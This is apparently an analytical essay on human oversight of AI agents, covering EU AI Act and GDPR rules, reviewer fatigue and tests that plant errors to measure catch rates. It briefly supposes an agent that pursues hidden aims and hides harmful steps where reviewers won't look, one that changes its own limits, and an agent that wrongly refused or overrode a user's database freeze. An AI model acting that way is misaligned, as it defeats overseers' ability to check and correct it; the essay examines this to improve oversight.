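The more severe the possible harm, the more valuable any effective precaution becomes, whether or not it involves a person. A list of approved payees may stop a large fraud more reliably than a tired manager, so severity alone doesn't make human oversight essential. An irreversible action has to be checked in advance, so a notification or a monthly review isn't enough, but software can also do the checking.

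The manager can risk her own budget, but she has no right to accept risks on behalf of outsiders such as the workshop. Software that enforces only her instructions won't protect the workshop unless she thought to include it. A human reviewer could weigh both sides' interests, provided the reviewer doesn't gain from approving the action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the person who approves an action not be someone who gains from it.

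The best reason to require human rather than automated oversight is uncertainty about the agent's aims. If the agent might be pursuing something other than its assigned goal, nobody can rely on its plan or its explanations, and an AI reviewer built on a similar model may have the same problem. Asking people to approve the agent's actions would help little, because an agent that could predict what they were unlikely to inspect could hide harmful steps there. People would need independent records of what the agent did and a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its cooperation.

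None of these considerations applies to an agent that orders forty chairs from a familiar supplier within a modest cap. Two apply to an agent that cancels the workshop's order, because the loss falls on an outsider and is hard to reverse. All four apply to an agent that runs critical systems and can change its own limits.

### Required strategic oversight, selective approval

An intermediate position is to require strategic oversight of every agent that can take consequential actions, and approval of individual actions only where the risk justifies it. A person would always have to set the agent's goals and limits, inspect its results and be able to stop it, but would not have to approve each web search.

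Baum and colleagues come closest to defending this, proposing limits set in advance that also state when the agent must involve a person. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends a similar arrangement on the grounds that the overseer's attention is scarce. It suggests defining what an agent may do without approval and requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. Mitchell and colleagues' preference for semi-autonomous agents is also compatible with this position.

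Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) supports much of the practice of human oversight. It acknowledges that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user can review, edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts, and can still intervene later. Anthropic says users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. But offering users this feature is different from supporting a law that requires them to use it.

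Baum and colleagues write about moral obligations, and the other two works are mostly about how to build and run agents. Making their proposals law would require a further reason to override a company's own choice. Harm to outsiders is one such reason, at least where liability would not protect them.

The intermediate position addresses the complaint about friction better than it addresses Green's and Elish's objections. A written plan can make a poor agent look acceptable just as an approval prompt can, and the manager who signed the agent's limits is easy to blame when those limits fail. Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that careful oversight takes time and attention that many people don't have, and that an employer's policies may restrict what an overseer can write into the limits.

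Another weakness of risk-based approval is that it classifies actions one at a time, so only a later inspection of results could catch a harmful pattern such as the secretary agent's refusals. It is also unclear how to divide oversight when several people share an agent or several agents negotiate with one another. Baum and colleagues consider only one person supervising one or more agents. They leave the case where an institution is in charge to later work, although many companies would use agents this way.

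The hardest unsolved question is who should decide which actions are consequential. The developer knows how agents tend to fail, but it doesn't know how a cancelled order would affect a particular workshop, and it has an incentive to require few approvals because that makes its product more convenient. The manager knows her suppliers but doesn't bear their losses. A regulator could represent outsiders, but it can't foresee every office's circumstances. If the agent decides, the safeguard depends on the same judgement it is meant to check.

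The people affected by an agent's actions know best what they stand to lose. Baum and colleagues want them to be able to challenge those actions, but point out that this requires recognised standing and the resources to use it. Even with both, the workshop's owner could object only if he knew that an agent was handling his order.

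## What the law requires and what would make a requirement effective

Laws on human oversight give the workshop's owner little protection when an agent cancels his order, but they give much more to a person in Europe whose loan application an agent rejects. The rules depend mostly on the kind of decision the agent makes. Some require a system that people can oversee, some require the company to name a competent overseer, and a few require a person to make the decision.

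### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

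Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding on developers, unlike the Model Context Protocol's "SHOULD", but it doesn't generally require a person to approve what a system does. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves a lot to judgement. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

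Baum and colleagues argue that limits set in advance are "arguably in line with Article 14". On their account, an agent's time in use includes the time a person spends writing its instructions and inspecting its record, as well as the time it spends acting. This reading is reasonable, but the article also calls for overseers who can monitor and stop the system, so a lender with excellent written limits would still need somebody who could switch the agent off.

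Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists duties to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. The article sets no ratio of overseers to systems or decisions, so one trained person could be responsible for thousands of loan decisions a day.

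Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, set start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were originally due to cover the listed uses from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already in use on the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A lender that installs an agent in November 2027 will therefore have a reason to avoid significant changes to its design.

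The same amendment relaxed the duty on AI literacy, which applies to AI of every kind. Companies used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support the development of that literacy.

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate legal category, and the Act's existing rules for AI systems and models cover them. An agent is high-risk if it is put to a high-risk use. The Commission calls its views on agents "preliminary".

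According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), keeping a person in the loop doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because the person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26.

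### Rules that reserve a decision for a person

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and already covers some agents. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, she has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still insist on human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

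A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the EU made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA about the data behind her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could escape the rule because it made no loans, and the lender often couldn't explain the score.

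The judgment concerned a score that one company sold to another. Its reasoning poses a problem for any lender whose staff nearly always follow an agent's recommendation, but a court would have to decide how far it applies to a lender's own software. European data protection authorities similarly say in their guidance that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

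The UK has loosened its version of this rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with permission to make significant decisions automatically, subject to safeguards. Companies must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify what counts as meaningful. A UK lender can usually leave a decision to software without needing one of the three exceptions that the EU requires, and a person gets involved only if the applicant asks.

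California goes further for one kind of decision. Since January 2025, state law has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. But the law sets no minimum time for this review and doesn't require any test of whether the reviewer would notice a bad recommendation from the software.

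### Flexible standards and voluntary guidance

The US military's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the phrase can't mean that a person approves every shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said it wanted people involved in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. That is much closer to strategic oversight than to action-level approval. The flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a missile-defence battery and an armed drone, but it makes a breach difficult to prove.

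Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary but more specific about agents than any of these laws. Besides approval checkpoints, it recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance and checking regularly that the approvals still work. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, also addresses oversight in its 2026 work on AI. Its recommendations bind a bank only if a national regulator turns them into rules.

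### The chairs and the loans

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent is in the EU. Buying office furniture isn't a high-risk use, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies, even if the agent can spend the whole annual budget without asking. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a company that makes furniture can't invoke it. If the workshop's owner trades under his own name, he could argue that the cancelled order affected him as significantly as a refused loan would have. That argument would be unusual, and it would probably fail for an order of forty chairs.

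He may at least find out that he is dealing with an agent. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people, such as one that emails suppliers. The rules don't give him a right to have a person reconsider the cancellation.

The law treats a loan-screening agent quite differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that could deny someone a loan among its examples of high-risk uses. The table shows how much depends on what the lender lets the agent do.

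| What the agent does | Must a person decide? | Must people be able to oversee and stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chairs from a company | No | No |
| Collects a loan applicant's documents without assessing her | Not at this step | Probably not |
| Scores the applicant for a loan officer | Yes, unless an Article 22 exception applies; an officer who merely follows the score may not count | From 2 December 2027 |
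| Refuses the applicant by itself | Yes, unless an Article 22 exception applies | From 2 December 2027 |

An EU directive on consumer credit also lets consumers ask for an explanation, express their view and request a review of the decision when a lender's assessment of them involves automated processing. Member States had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Because the directive covers partly automated assessments, a lender can't avoid it by adding an employee who signs the refusals.

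These categories are a poor match for the definition of a consequential action used for agents. An agent can wire £60,000 to a fraudster without anyone breaching an oversight law, while one that ranks applicants for a £500 loan needs a trained overseer. The EU rules are designed to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company is mostly free to risk its own money. The gap is more troubling for outsiders such as the workshop, because the law doesn't require the company to consider their losses before the agent acts.

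### What an overseer needs

An overseer can satisfy any of these rules on paper and still catch few problems. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

| Condition | For a loan officer | Closest part of the AI Act |
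|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | She can reverse a refusal before the applicant receives it | Overruling and stopping the system; "authority" |
| Access to the facts | She sees the payslips as well as the score | Understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system |
| Self-control | She is rested enough to read the twentieth file properly | Awareness of automation bias |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to find mistakes, and her bonus doesn't depend on speed | Nothing explicit in Article 14 or 26 |

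The conditions help explain why adding a human overseer often disappoints. Jason Lemkin wanted to protect his database, but Replit's software gave him no way to enforce the freeze. Anthropic's testers could read the dangerous command and had a button to block it, yet most approved it, which suggests they lacked attention or motivation.

The AI Act is strongest on power and information. It is weaker on self-control, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be too tired to resist it. A lender could also employ trained reviewers with full authority and still have poor oversight if it pays them by the number of files they close. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the design of oversight as including technology, the selection and training of people, and their working conditions. A regulator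 who inspects only the software will miss problems with staffing, training and working conditions.

### Remedies for tired reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists ways to keep overseers effective. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi drew the list mostly from research on other kinds of automation and didn't test the remedies on people supervising agents, so evidence that they work in that setting has to come from other studies.

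An agent can make fewer requests for review by finishing a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, while software checks whatever needs no judgement. A loan officer who sees twenty refusals side by side might notice that the agent has treated every part-time income as zero, which she could easily miss if the files arrived an hour apart. Batching delays decisions, and it is unsuitable for actions that take effect before she reviews them. The benefit is mostly unproven. Fewer requests worked better in Turan's simulation, but Turan assumed that a reviewer's attention runs out.

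Better evidence supports making people think before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. A loan officer who forms her own view of every application does the work the agent was supposed to save her, but she could do this for one application in twenty.

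A company can plant known mistakes in the review queue and give reviewers who miss several of them a break, a different task or more training. Airports have used this method for years. Software adds images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener notices. The method works well as a measurement, and Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. But someone must keep writing realistic errors and make sure that missed ones never take effect.

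Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making mistakes less rare. In a 2005 experiment led by Jeremy Wolfe, volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reviewers of a good agent also rarely encounter what they are looking for. It would take many planted errors to make mistakes appear in half of what they review, and each one uses up a review.

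**Rotation** moves reviewers between tasks, or between working with and without an agent, and divides long runs into shifts. Catch rates among Anthropic's testers declined after 50 prompts, which makes rotation seem sensible but doesn't show that a change of task would restore their attention. Working without the agent is also meant to preserve the skill needed to judge its work. Rotation requires more trained people, and some context is lost at every handover. Someone who takes over in the fourth hour of a seven-hour run has to reconstruct what the agent has been doing.

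Reviewers should be independent of those who gain from the decisions they check. For example, a loan officer who checks refusals shouldn't earn a bonus for clearing them quickly. The best evidence comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so separation may not explain the whole effect.

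An independent reviewer costs money and usually knows less about the job. An office manager who wants new chairs has a reason to approve the order, but she is also the person most likely to notice that they are the wrong height. A company with three employees may have no one else to review the order.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest watching how reviewers behave. Reviewers who spend less time on each case while approving as many as before may be paying less attention, but they or the agent may also be getting better at the job. The same ambiguity affected the study of code reviewers. Another proposal is to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. It is new, and nobody appears to have tested it.

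### A required catch rate

Langer and colleagues describe two ways regulators could check compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist covering whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained. This is cheap, but a company can satisfy every item without reducing any risk, which is close to Green's complaint about oversight rules. The other is an empirical test in which people oversee the real system for a set time, to measure whether they detect and correct its errors. That takes money and expertise, and the result may not carry over to another workplace.

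Planting errors is a fairly cheap way to run the empirical test. Suppose a regulator let lenders rely on human review only if their reviewers catch at least 80% of serious planted errors. Because reviewers can be lucky in a single test, a lender that plants 100 errors would need its reviewers to catch at least 87 to show with 95% confidence that their true rate is above 80%. A team with a true catch rate of 90% would pass about 88% of the time. A team as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would catch about 14 of the 100 errors.

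Testing one reviewer on 100 planted errors takes about 56 working days if the reviewer checks 180 cases a day and one in 100 is planted. Testing five reviewers as a team takes about 11 days. At $2 a review, the 100 extra reviews cost $200, and writing convincing errors would probably cost far more.

The minimum shouldn't be the same for every use. If a review never blocks anything it shouldn't, the break-even formula gives

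minimum catch rate = c ÷ (p·L)

where c is the cost of a review, p the chance that the decision is harmful and L the loss. If checking a refusal costs $10, one refusal in 20 is wrong and each wrong refusal does $400 of harm, reviewers must catch more than half of the mistakes to be worth their cost. A regulator would count the applicant's losses in L, as well as the lender's. It might also want a floor for severe or irreversible harm, whatever the formula gives.

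A rule of this kind would need at least three other parts. It would have to cap the share of good cases that reviewers wrongly block. It would also have to specify how often planted errors appear, because people can miss more of them when they are rare. In Wolfe's experiment, people found 93% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but only 70% when tools were rare. Finally, it would have to specify when to repeat the test, for instance after a major update to the agent or a change of staff.

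Article 14 of the EU AI Act already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and companies that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management. The others are still being developed, so a standard on oversight could still include a measured test. Langer and colleagues warn that until there is something concrete, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available.

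### Objections to measuring reviewers

The most obvious objection is surveillance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that these methods monitor people at work and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. A reviewer who fears for her job may block anything doubtful or spend her day looking for the planted cases. Testing the team instead of each person would reduce the pressure, but it wouldn't show who needs a break. If AI software scored the reviewers, it might also be high-risk under the AI Act, whose listed uses include tools for managing workers.

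The other danger is gaming. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people are rewarded for meeting it, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect it to apply here. A lender that writes its own planted errors can make them easy. If the planted errors all involve a missing zero, for example, reviewers may learn to spot that and stop looking for anything else. An outside body could write the errors, change them often, and compare the scores with mistakes later found through complaints and audits. If a team catches 90% of planted errors while complaints keep rising, the test isn't measuring how well the team catches real ones.

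An examiner can easily plant a misread payslip, but some errors are harder because people don't agree on the right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions and that no system can satisfy all of them at once, so a regulator would have to choose one before it could say that a reviewer had missed an unfair refusal. The examiner could still test for some unfairness by planting two files that differ only in the applicant's name and checking whether the reviewer notices that the agent has treated them differently. A catch rate also doesn't measure harm that builds up over a year of decisions that are each defensible.

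Small businesses would find all this expensive. Langer and colleagues note that unclear requirements already burden companies without a compliance department the most, and such a company may make too few decisions for a test. A trade association could run shared tests, or the software's developer could test the review screen with people who resemble its customers. Either would be less accurate than testing the company's own staff.

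Finally, a catch rate might show that a company doesn't need a human reviewer. On Anthropic's planted commands, the automated reviewer alone would have met an 80% standard, and the testers would have fallen far short. If a rule is meant to stop dangerous commands, that is a good reason to let companies meet the standard with software, either alone or combined with people. But an applicant who is refused a loan has a right to a human hearing regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches, so a lender whose software passed every test would still have to provide someone who can listen to her and change the decision.
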